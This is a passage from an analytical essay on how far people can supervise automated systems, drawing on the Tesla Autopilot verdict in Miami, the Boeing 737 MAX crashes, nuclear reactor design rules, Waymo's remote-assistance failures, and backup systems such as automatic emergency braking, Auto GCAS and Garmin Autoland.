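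McGee, the driver, had plenty of physical control over the car. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching, which is about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He would have needed roughly 180 feet to stop under hard braking, so an attentive driver would have had about 9 seconds to react. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the 45 mph limit that Autopilot observed on such roads.

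But McGee was hardly supervising. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the fatal trip and was a single warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this without significantly restricting his use of the system. According to its manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet drivers could switch it on elsewhere. That day, the car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but did not sound an alarm or brake.

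Few cases of supervision in name only are better documented. The company's own data showed that the supervisor kept failing to supervise, but the arrangement continued.

McGee accepted that he had been responsible for driving safely. He also testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that his admission did not clear Tesla, because under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes if each contributed substantially.

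In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled with the victims separately. The punitive award is hard to interpret because the plaintiffs also presented evidence suggesting that Tesla had hidden or lost crash data, and the jury may have wanted to punish that.

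Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case tracker, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Tesla had argued in its post-trial motion that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. Business groups make the fullest case for that position in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that everyone knows the danger of not watching the road, and that a company should not have to pay when a reckless driver misuses a useful feature.

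Others focus on the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) calls them baseless because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. This limit would still leave Tesla owing roughly $130 million in punitive damages.

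In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in 2023, the jury found that Tesla bore no blame; the driver had been drinking, as Marquette University Law School notes. One verdict is limited evidence, and Tesla has settled many other cases, which leaves no public finding on how much of the fault was the driver's. *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD* (DaSilva, 2026) covers one settlement involving the company's more advanced driver-assistance system, and *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) covers another case.

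Elish's idea does not obviously apply to crashes in which the person plainly was in control. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports the NTSB's finding that a driver whose Tesla hit a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

### Boeing and the pilots

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the clearest evidence against a simple form of Elish's claim. In both, flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing's chief executive suggested in April 2019 that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures, which is roughly what Elish would predict for the first weeks after an accident.

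In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA over the software. That November it accepted liability for compensating the families of people killed in the second crash, in Ethiopia, and did not try to blame the pilots. No jury therefore had to divide the fault by percentage, as one did in Miami. US prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing employee, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

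These cases suggest a narrower claim than Elish's title might imply. Operators are likely to take the blame early, and a surviving operator may be the only one to face a criminal court, but the manufacturer can end up paying most of the damages when victims sue. Three famous cases cannot establish even that as a rule. Legal blame also doesn't measure how much control someone had. McGee deserved much of the blame by almost any account, but Tesla was still relying on supervision that was often missing.

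### Whether the fault lies in supervision itself

People who hold the safeguard view reply that bad design and poor training are to blame for all this. They argue that a company has not properly tested supervision if it gives its operators misleading instruments or lets an inattentive driver restart the system 23 times.

They can quote Bainbridge in support, since she spent much of her paper on remedies. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on simulators. She wanted training to teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and displays to show the target values next to the actual ones. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had enough time. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable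 automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

Bainbridge's position depends heavily on how much time the operator has, and it is more hopeful for a reactor crew with half an hour than for a driver with four seconds. Her remedies are also demanding. Extra alarms can confuse the operator, and artificial computer failures might keep him alert but would teach him to distrust the system. She concluded that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs help, may require the greatest investment in training. Owners probably see the least reason to pay for training on such systems, and Tesla's customers received none.

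The Miami plaintiffs' proposals show how the two positions differ. They said the car should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The first two measures would have kept supervision within the driver's ability and made him do it, as the safeguard view recommends. Automatic braking would have protected the victims even if he never looked up.

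An experiment could test whether supervisors miss faults because of poor design and training or because of supervision itself. Researchers would give the same sudden fault, with the same time to respond, to people controlling by hand, to ordinary supervisors, and to supervisors with good displays, recent practice and attention monitoring. The fault would have to come without warning after weeks of trouble-free running, since people who expect a failure watch for it. If the well-supported supervisors caught about as many faults as the manual controllers, and kept doing so as the machine became more reliable, the problem would be design and training. If they got steadily worse as failures became rarer, the problem would be supervision itself, as the nominal-supervision view holds. The researchers would also have to count harmful interventions, because a supervisor who intervened too readily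 could otherwise score well.

Tesla's Autopilot recall was a rough version of this test. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's controls did not sufficiently ensure that drivers paid attention, and Tesla responded with the recall. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought the changes would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash, but conceded that his phone might have distracted him anyway. NHTSA later noted 20 crashes after the recall. We would also need to know the miles driven on Autopilot before and after the recall, and how many times drivers caught an error in time, to tell whether stricter monitoring had made them better supervisors.

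## The case for systems that never need a fast human response

Stricter monitoring is meant to make a driver like McGee a better supervisor. People who hold the no-reliance view would rather build the car so that nobody's safety depends on him looking up in time.

Supporters of such systems can start from Bainbridge's remark that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response. Her example was a pressurised water reactor, where even an operator who had been running the plant by hand could not help, because the earlier readings would have given no warning. For slower failures, where the process can safely run on for several minutes, she thought a person could work out what was happening and then shut it down. For failures of intermediate speed, heavily rehearsed responses may buy time. If the emergency calls for more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine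 should do some of them and a well-practised operator the rest.

Under the no-reliance view, designers must build a machine that either deals with a fault completely or brings the system to a state that stays safe for as long as people need. People still diagnose the fault, repair it and decide when to restart, and they can step in early if they notice something. But designers may not count on early intervention when working out whether the system is safe. This is practical because nobody has to settle whether supervisors can stay alert, since the design works even if they can't.

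### The 30-minute rule

The nuclear industry applies this principle most explicitly. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's requirements, as summarised by Lackman and Söderlund (2013) in *Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed*, automatic safety systems must at first handle foreseen accidents by themselves, so that operators have 30 minutes before they need to act. This is meant to keep operators from jumping to conclusions and intervening wrongly, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they shut off the pumps. During the 30 minutes, operators should still be able to follow what the automatic systems are doing and with what effect, so that they understand the situation when they need to act.

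The rule restricts what the plant's owner may claim when applying for a licence, and usually leaves the operators free to act. If a pump fails to start, an operator may start it in the second minute, but the owner can't rely on that action to argue that the accident will end safely.

Some plants also limit operators' ability to intervene. According to Lackman and Söderlund, the industry tended to reduce operators' means of stopping automatic safety functions after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. At a Swedish plant they visited, operators had no way to intervene in most of those functions. Its managers were cautious about automating ordinary operation, however, because they didn't want passive operators who trusted the automation too much. They made an exception for jobs such as starting a turbine, which involved so many tasks and so much information that automation worked better. A plant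 can therefore keep its operators busy during normal operation without depending on them in the first minutes of an accident.

Countries differ on how long a plant should be able to go without operator action. Germany uses 30 minutes, and British regulators expect automatic protection against any fault that needs a response within about that time. Canada's requirements for new plants allow 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for actions elsewhere, since workers have to get to the equipment. The United States has no single period for all plants. Applicants there have to show that a crew can complete each "credited" action, meaning one the safety analysis relies on, in the time available. An American Nuclear Society standard suggests time allowances that vary with the type of event, and the analyses for some older plants credit action after about 10 minutes.

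All of this applies only to foreseen accidents. On 25 July 2006 a short circuit in the switchyard outside the Forsmark 1 reactor in Sweden sent a surge into the plant. The reactor tripped, but the surge knocked out several of the plant's uninterruptible power supplies. Two of the four emergency diesel generators then failed to supply power automatically, and the operators lost many of their readings, including the positions of the control rods. After 22 minutes they connected the two generators by hand, which restored their readings, and confirmed that the rods were inserted.

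Lackman and Söderlund take this as evidence that the operator is a vital layer of protection, and they have a point, since the automatic systems could not have restored that power by themselves. But they also report the investigators' estimate that if all four power trains had failed, a meltdown would have been likely after about eight hours without human action. Forsmark therefore needed people to act, but not quickly, which fits the no-reliance view quite well, provided that the designers leave people a means to act. At Vandellòs in Spain in 1989, a turbine fire melted the pipes carrying compressed air to most of the plant's valves. Staff could still turn the valves because each one had a handwheel, and they restored the heat removal system the next day.

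### Passive cooling and smaller crews

An ordinary plant can go half an hour without operator action only if its pumps, generators and sensors all work. Passive cooling relies instead on gravity, evaporation and the tendency of hot water to rise. Westinghouse designed its AP1000, a large reactor now running in China and the United States, to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident without operator action or outside power.

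Small reactors can go much longer without human action, because they make less heat for a given amount of water. A thousand tonnes of water absorbs about 2.5 million megajoules as it warms from room temperature and boils away. Suppose the decay heat stays at 1 per cent of full power, which overstates it after the first few hours. A large reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts would then give off 30 megawatts and boil the water away in about 23 hours. A 250-megawatt reactor would take more than 11 days.

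The American company NuScale has designed reactors of that second size. Each one sits inside a steel vessel in a shared pool. If the power fails, valves open without electricity, steam from the reactor condenses on the cold wall of the vessel, and the water runs back to the core. NuScale says this cooling can continue indefinitely without power, an operator or added water, because by the time the pool has boiled away, air can carry off the remaining heat.

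This has changed how many people the NRC requires. Its normal staffing rules require at least four licensed operators for a single reactor and do not cover control rooms that run more than two. NuScale's safety analysis relies on no operator action in any of the accidents the plant must be designed to withstand, and the company tested crews on a simulator of a control room for 12 reactors. In 2021 the NRC accepted three licensed operators as the minimum for all 12. An earthquake could put every reactor on the site in trouble at once, and three operators would be alarmingly few if any of the reactors needed them within the hour. No NuScale plant has operated yet, so the evidence comes from analysis and simulation.

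The analysis has needed correcting. In 2020 the NRC's independent advisory committee pointed out that passive cooling could itself create a hazard. Boron dissolved in the water helps to hold down the chain reaction, but steam leaves it behind, so condensed steam contains hardly any. This water could collect outside the core during a long cool-down. If operators then pumped in more water to help, they might push that water into the core and restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design to keep the water mixed. The episode supports the no-reliance view in one way, since the dangerous step would have been a well-meant human intervention. It also shows how much depends on reviewers spotting problems that the designers missed.

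Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, a newer licensing route designed for advanced reactors, takes this reasoning further. It has a category for plants that need no human action to keep the public safe and whose safety features can withstand credible human errors. Operators at these plants don't need individual NRC licences. The owner trains and examines them under a general licence, but they must still monitor the plant and be able to shut it down. The details may change, as the NRC proposed a further overhaul of reactor licensing in July (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

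Lighter qualifications don't reduce safety as long as the list of foreseen accidents is good enough. But if an accident that isn't on the list happens, the people on shift may be less prepared for it than a conventional crew.

### A reactor in Indiana, adjusted from Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test that was also motivated partly by the hope of needing fewer operators per reactor. Computers in Idaho adjusted the power of a reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, about 2,000 kilometres away, through a Microsoft cloud centre in Virginia. The team first used an ordinary digital control loop, then made it more autonomous by combining reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, with a simulation of the reactor. The software's task was to smooth out small fluctuations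 and hold the power steady, and nobody on site moved a control rod by hand while it did this. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, describes the test as a first for the United States.

The reactor, PUR-1, has a nominal power of 10 kilowatts. Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) compares the reactor's output to that of about ten microwave ovens. A large power reactor produces about 300,000 times as much heat.

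The software also controlled very little. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a motor-driven auxiliary rod in the reactor pool that contains indium foil. It is separate from the three real control rods and changes the power only slightly. Readings leave the reactor through a one-way link, and commands go back only to the auxiliary rod's own controller, so the software has no route into the reactor's control system. In slides for a federal programme review, Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the Purdue work, describes a further safeguard in the project's design for semi-autonomous control. Fixed rules limit which actions the software may consider. It then discards any that it predicts would break a safety limit and picks the best of the rest.

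The reactor's own protection system could shut it down at any time during the test, and NRC rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever such a reactor is running. The test therefore showed that software can make small adjustments remotely with very strong safeguards in place, but it is weak evidence about a reactor without them.

The Purdue team compared its digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the reactor and takes in its readings, with the reactor itself as operators raised the power from zero to 10 per cent, then to 65 per cent, and returned it to zero, twice. The predicted power differed from the measured power by 9.2 per cent on average. That seems accurate enough for advice and small adjustments, but not for setting a trip limit. Running the twin at a distance from the reactor also adds delay. The twin has to complete each update within a second, and encrypting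 and sending the data takes about 0.39 seconds of that. Connections also drop out, so the team built an estimator that predicts the reactor's state until the readings return.

Chatzidakis hopes that staff hundreds or thousands of miles away could one day watch several small reactors at once, which would reduce costs. That only makes sense if none of the reactors ever needs a fast response from them.

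### Why Google gave up on the driver

Google decided that its cars should not rely on a human driver after watching its own employees use them. In autumn 2012, it lent cars that could drive themselves on freeways to staff outside the project for their commutes. According to Google's October 2015 progress report, the volunteers signed a promise to pay attention the whole time and knew that a camera was filming them, but one man turned round at 65 mph to look for his laptop on the back seat so he could charge his phone. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on make-up and that one had fallen asleep. He said the company decided within days of the nap to work only on cars that needed no human intervention.

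Google considered ways of keeping drivers engaged but was put off, partly because an alert could get drivers' eyes back on the road without restoring their grasp of the situation, which is Bainbridge's point about the mental picture. In 2014 it unveiled a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Google's trial had no comparison group, and the company published no count of how many people misbehaved, so it was not a strict experiment. It was still a sensible basis for a design decision, because a company that plans to sell many cars has to worry about the worst drivers as well as the average ones.

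The project became Waymo in 2016, and its robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. If the software can't resolve something, such as which lane a line of traffic cones leaves open, it can request help from a remote adviser, who looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a path. Waymo compared this service to phoning a friend in a 2024 description. The adviser does not steer the car, which remains in control and can reject the advice.

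This arrangement follows the nuclear rule fairly closely. The car handles the first seconds by itself, braking or swerving if necessary, and requests human help only when it can wait for an answer. If the answer is slow, the car stays still. Having a remote driver steer with a joystick would be much worse, because a lost connection would be an emergency.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and it says they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked a human adviser to confirm that it was safe to go. So many asked at once that requests piled up, and cars stood waiting at junctions that were already jammed. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It later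 said that it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when the fleet was small, and that it would change the software to account for regional power cuts.

In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 advisers on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. An example with invented figures shows how such a system jams. Suppose 70 advisers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten minutes of driving, they send fewer than 100 requests a minute, and hardly any have to queue. If a power cut then makes the cars ask twice as often, the advisers can't keep up, and the queue grows until about 300 cars are stopped at any moment, each for about two minutes.

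A two-minute wait is harmless for a car parked at the kerb, but three hundred cars stopped in the road can be dangerous, especially if an ambulance has to get past. Waymo had made each car safe by letting it wait, but had not allowed for a large part of the fleet waiting at once. With a human supervisor in each car, the cars would not have had to queue for help.

This failure is serious, but it doesn't undermine the central claim of the no-reliance view, since no passenger's life depended on a quick answer. It does show that stopping is safe only in some places and for limited numbers of cars. A designer who relies on slow human help also has to plan for everybody needing it at once, as nuclear regulators do when one control room serves 12 reactors.

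### The freeway closures

The second failure is more damaging. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets.

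In San Francisco the cars had asked for help too often, but here they drove into places where they should not have been. A remote adviser can prevent that only if the car detects that it needs advice, and adding staff would not help when it doesn't. An attentive driver would very probably have understood what a line of patrol cars meant.

Remote help is workable in a city because a car can stop safely while it waits for advice, but stopping safely is much harder on a freeway. At 65 mph a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so it can't carry on at full speed while an adviser looks at the pictures. It has to slow down or stop, and a stationary car in a freeway lane is itself a hazard.

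Defenders of the no-reliance view seem partly right to answer that Waymo's overall crash record looks good by the company's own analysis, and that the people at the wheel in Google's trial did not stay attentive. But their view requires the machine to deal with the fault or reach a safe state, and these cars did neither until someone intervened or they got lucky. By that standard, the cars were not ready for those freeways. California's ban correctly applied the standard, which rules out running a system where its automatic response isn't reliable enough.

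### Whether the dependence only moves

Critics object that this approach only shifts the reliance on people to the engineers who write the software and the staff who answer the questions. Bainbridge had also warned about designers' errors. She said that people who had collected figures on these errors were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret, which made it difficult to compare designers with the operators they wanted to replace.

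PUR-1's automatic trip, for example, which Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University* mentions, is only as reliable as the readings it uses. In February 2021, after staff had recalibrated the power measurement, an operator was running the reactor at what the instruments showed as 85 per cent of nominal power. NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 28, 2021* (2021) records that the operator caught the error by noticing that the coolant was warming faster than it should at that power. The reactor was in fact above its licensed limit. The stakes were low at 10 kilowatts, and the error was a human one, but software working from the same power reading would have kept the reactor above the limit unless someone had programmed it to check the temperature as well.

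Remote staff make mistakes as well. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent a remote adviser a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The adviser wrongly answered no, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. Nobody had hurried the adviser, and the car had waited for an answer as intended.

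The objection is accurate, but whether it favours a supervisor on the spot depends on the conditions in which each person has to decide. McGee was alone, with his phone on the floor, and had about 9 seconds. An engineer has months, and colleagues and regulators can check the work, as the NRC's advisers did with NuScale's boron. An adviser helping a stationary car has perhaps half a minute. The engineer and the adviser have much better conditions for judgement than McGee had, so moving decisions to them is a gain, even though they still get some wrong.

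The drawback is that two cars with the same software may well make the same mistake at a road closure, as several of Waymo's did, whereas two human drivers would usually judge it separately. A design flaw stays in every copy of the software until someone finds it. One correction can then fix every copy, which training has never done for human drivers.

This view is hardest to apply to aircraft. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and gave an aircraft in flight as an exception, because the crew have to keep it stable until it lands. Garmin's Autoland can choose an airport and land certain small aircraft if the pilot collapses, so engineers can automate even this task when the aircraft is sound. No airliner has an equivalent, and a crew that loses both engines at 2,800 feet still has to respond quickly.

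## The case for keeping the person in control with the machine as backup

A crew that has to respond within seconds has a better chance of doing so if it is already flying the aircraft. People who hold the active-control view would therefore reverse the usual roles. The person would stay in the loop by controlling the system, while the machine, which can monitor all day, would step in only when the person is about to cross some limit.

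Banks, Eriksson and colleagues, in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, make this case for cars. They analysed video of 12 people driving a Tesla with Autopilot on public roads in England for about 40 minutes each. Eleven took their hands off the wheel long enough to set off a warning, which at the time took 60 seconds. Four were at some point wrong about which mode the car was in. One of these drivers, wanting to see whether Autopilot would take an exit, kept both hands hovering off the wheel. A slight touch switched Autopilot off, the driver didn't notice, and for a moment nobody was steering.

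The sample was small, and the researchers were prompting the drivers to switch Autopilot on and off for another study, so the video cannot show how common such mistakes are. Banks and colleagues concluded that a driver should keep control of the steering, the speed or both, or else hand everything to a Level 4 car. They agree with the no-reliance view that Level 2 is a bad place to stop, but they also offer something to build until Level 4 is good enough.

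### Five kinds of backup

| Backup | What triggers it | How the person can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | The car is closing on an obstacle and the driver is not braking enough | Usually by steering or pressing the accelerator firmly |
| Shared steering | The car moves away from the path the computer has calculated | By turning the wheel against the motor |
| Flight-envelope protection | The pilot's command would take the aircraft past a set limit | On a Boeing 777, by using more force; on an Airbus, not with the sidestick |
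| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | The aircraft is about to run out of room to pull up | With an override |
| Garmin Autoland | Somebody presses a button, or the pilot appears unable to fly | By pressing the autopilot disconnect button |

Emergency braking shows a drawback of leaving the person in charge. To stop short of a stationary object, a car at speed v that can slow down at a rate a must start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before it would hit. At 30 metres per second and 7 metres per second squared, that is 2.1 seconds. But a driver may still be planning to swerve at that point, since moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes only about 0.9 seconds. If the system brakes at 2.1 seconds, it will sometimes interrupt drivers who would have avoided the object themselves, but if it waits until 0.9 seconds, the car will hit the object at about 82 km/h instead of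 108. Below roughly 45 km/h, the system can wait until it is too late to swerve and still stop the car in time.

Drivers react to false alarms. One of the drivers in England got a collision warning about a car waiting in a turning lane, and drove the rest of the way without Autopilot. Even so, emergency braking has a good record. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared crash rates for cars with and without it. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often. The warning alone cut these crashes by about a quarter.

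In shared steering, a motor gently pushes the wheel towards the computer's path while the driver holds it. The driver can feel which way the computer is steering and resist. A UN regulation limits the force needed to resist to 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. Designers can make the motor push all the time, or only when the car strays outside a band around the middle of the lane. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the NRC, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) describe a 2015 experiment in which continuous guidance harmed lane-keeping more than guidance that let drivers steer for themselves part of the time.

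Envelope protection stops the pilot's commands from taking the aircraft outside its "envelope", the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. In normal operation, an Airbus will not bank beyond 67 degrees or raise its nose far enough to stall, whatever the pilot does with the stick. This lets a frightened pilot pull the stick all the way back without judging where the limit is. The protection helped on flight 1549, but on Qantas flight 72 it acted on false readings. It can also stop working when the computers lose reliable data, as it did on Air France 447.

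Automatic ground-collision avoidance, or Auto GCAS, can fly an aircraft for a few seconds to keep it from hitting the ground. In an F-16 fighter, the computer compares the flight path with a stored terrain map and keeps calculating whether rolling upright and pulling up hard would still clear the ground. It acts at almost the last moment when this would work, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. According to Aerospace Testing International, the system prompts the pilot first, takes control if the pilot doesn't respond, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. The pilot can override the system, according to Defence Blog.

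Fighter pilots need such a system partly because hard turns can make them pass out. Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) describes the fourth confirmed save. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, says the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups during development without a failure.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* makes the largest claim. It attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying into the ground with the aircraft under control, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these, which would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. All these numbers come from organisations that built or bought the system, and the 98 per cent is an estimate of what it could do. The saves are hard to dispute, since an unconscious pilot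 alone in a diving aircraft could not have recovered without the system.

### Autoland's first emergency

*Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, describes a backup for a pilot who cannot fly at all. Autoland starts when someone presses a button, but it can also start automatically after the pilot has done nothing for a long time, after a spell of unstable flight, or after the cabin loses pressure. If the cabin loses pressure, the aircraft first descends automatically, by default to 15,000 feet, and Autoland starts if nobody has cancelled the descent. Autoland then picks a runway within 200 nautical miles, lands and brakes to a stop. It cannot detect or avoid other aircraft, and it will not break off the landing if something is blocking the runway.

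The first real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to the operator's account, quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once, and the automatic descent and Autoland engaged as designed. The pilots were fit to fly but left Autoland on because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the pressure had gone, and could not use one part of the system without the rest. Autoland broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

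The aviation news site The Air Current explains why this worried people. Airliners that land themselves in fog have two or three of each critical part. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept less redundancy in Autoland by arguing that an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed will probably crash without it. That reasoning does not cover working pilots. If, to use invented figures, Autoland fails once in 1,000 landings, it greatly improves the chances of a passenger alone with an unconscious pilot. But if a working crew would fail only once in 10,000 such emergencies, using Autoland instead makes a crash ten times as likely.

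The King Air's pilots may well have been right, since nobody knows what either figure would have been that day. But they ended up supervising a system that Garmin had not designed to be supervised. The flight manual supplement restricts Autoland to emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated, and does not mention that it can't break off a landing. One of the pilots said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). According to The Air Current, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for a crash, which is what Elish would predict.

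Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, and that this was still its only recorded use in an emergency. One success is very little evidence of how often Autoland would fail.

### The Delft experiment

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, compared supervising with driving under a backup. They put 91 students in a simple desktop driving simulator at Delft University of Technology and assigned them at random to seven groups:

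- Two groups supervised a Level 2 system, one with a hand on the wheel and one with hands off.
- Four groups drove by hand with a backup, which steered and slowed the car when an eye tracker showed that the driver was distracted. For two of these groups, the backup acted only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. One group with each version could see on the dashboard when the backup was active. The others believed they were driving an ordinary car.
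- One group drove by hand with no automation.

Everyone also had to memorise and repeat numbers on a laptop to one side. The drive lasted less than three minutes, and the supervisors' speed was set at 70 km/h. A fallen tree appeared after about a minute, leaving roughly 5 seconds to respond, and a stalled motorcycle appeared after about two minutes, leaving roughly 2 seconds. The researchers had programmed the automation to miss both.

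The supervisors were distracted for 75 per cent of the drive, compared with 54 per cent for drivers with a backup and 53 per cent for those with no automation. The supervisors failed to respond to 16 of 52 hazards, or 31 per cent. Ten of the 13 who had their hands off the wheel did nothing about the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who kept a hand on the wheel. Drivers with a backup did not notice the hazard or did not try to avoid it in only 3 of 102 cases.

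Despite the backup's apparent advantage, drivers who had it hit the hazards 45 times, while those with no automation never did. The automation was in control on impact in 30 of the 45 collisions. In 19, the driver was trying to avoid the hazard but could not regain control. The researchers attributed another 18 to system faults. Because of a timing error, the eye tracker counted drivers as attentive again only after they had looked at the road for 4 seconds instead of the intended 2, and the motorcycle hazard allowed them only about 2 seconds.

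The 31 and 3 per cent are also not quite comparable. The researchers checked recordings for steering and braking by supervisors, but relied on an experimenter's notes for drivers with a backup. Some of those drivers may not have met both hazards. At 70 km/h the motorcycle was more than 2,300 metres along the route, and the backup that acted on eye movements alone slowed its drivers so much that they covered an average of only 1,937 metres.

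Cabrall and colleagues warn against taking the absolute numbers at face value. The finding on attention is more convincing, because the eye tracker measured it the same way for everyone. People who had to drive looked at the road more than people who only had to watch, and having a backup did not noticeably change that. The collisions suggest that a backup has to give up control as soon as the driver acts, as emergency braking usually does.

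### Shifting the work back and forth

The Delft backup is a form of adaptive automation, in which the machine's share of the work changes during operation. The operator's command, a drop in performance, an event in the plant, or bodily signs of overload such as heart activity may trigger the change. In theory, operators get more help when they are overloaded and more to do when they are bored, which also keeps them in practice.

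O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved performance, though not in every study. Only one experiment they found directly tested whether it helps people notice when automation fails. In that 1996 experiment, people who were not professional pilots supervised an automatic engine monitor in a flight simulation. After a period of monitoring the engines by hand, they were about 66 per cent better at noticing its failures. Most of the other studies also used students or other novices on simplified tasks. Several compared adaptive automation with no automation at all, so any kind of automation might have produced the same benefit.

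The review also found little guidance on when to switch control between the person and the machine. If a measure of workload hovers around the threshold for switching, control could switch back and forth every few seconds. Too many possible arrangements could leave operators unsure which tasks are currently theirs.

Every nuclear example in the review leaves the main choice to the operators. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor lets them choose between manual operation, step-by-step guidance and automatic operation. If the reactor trips or something else goes badly wrong, the control system returns to manual, although the separate protection system still works. This is nearly the opposite of the theory, because the crew get work back just as they become busy. The French utility EDF built a prototype that let operators choose how much of a procedure to automate, but nobody published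 a test of it.

The NuScale plans that the reviewers found in 2016 come closer to active control. The automation would start up the reactor in stages, and operators would check each stage before starting the next. They would also occasionally do some automated tasks by hand. Nobody can keep a modern reactor steady by hand all day, so active control of one probably has to mean something like this.

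### Whether people lean on the backup

Critics point out that the person still gets tired and makes mistakes. A backup corrects only the mistakes its designers built it to detect, and emergency braking does little for a driver who misjudges a bend. Supporters can rightly reply that the person and the machine tend to fail in different ways, so each can catch some of the other's errors. But this doesn't help when a drowsy driver makes an error that the machine cannot detect.

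Keeping people in control also gives up much of the benefit of automation. If driverless cars crash far less than human drivers, every year of manual driving causes avoidable deaths. This is an argument for Level 4, which Banks and colleagues accept, but not for Level 2. Active control is harder to defend in aviation. Airliners cruise only 1,000 feet above one another, and the rules for that airspace require automatic altitude control because pilots cannot hold altitude precisely enough by hand for hours.

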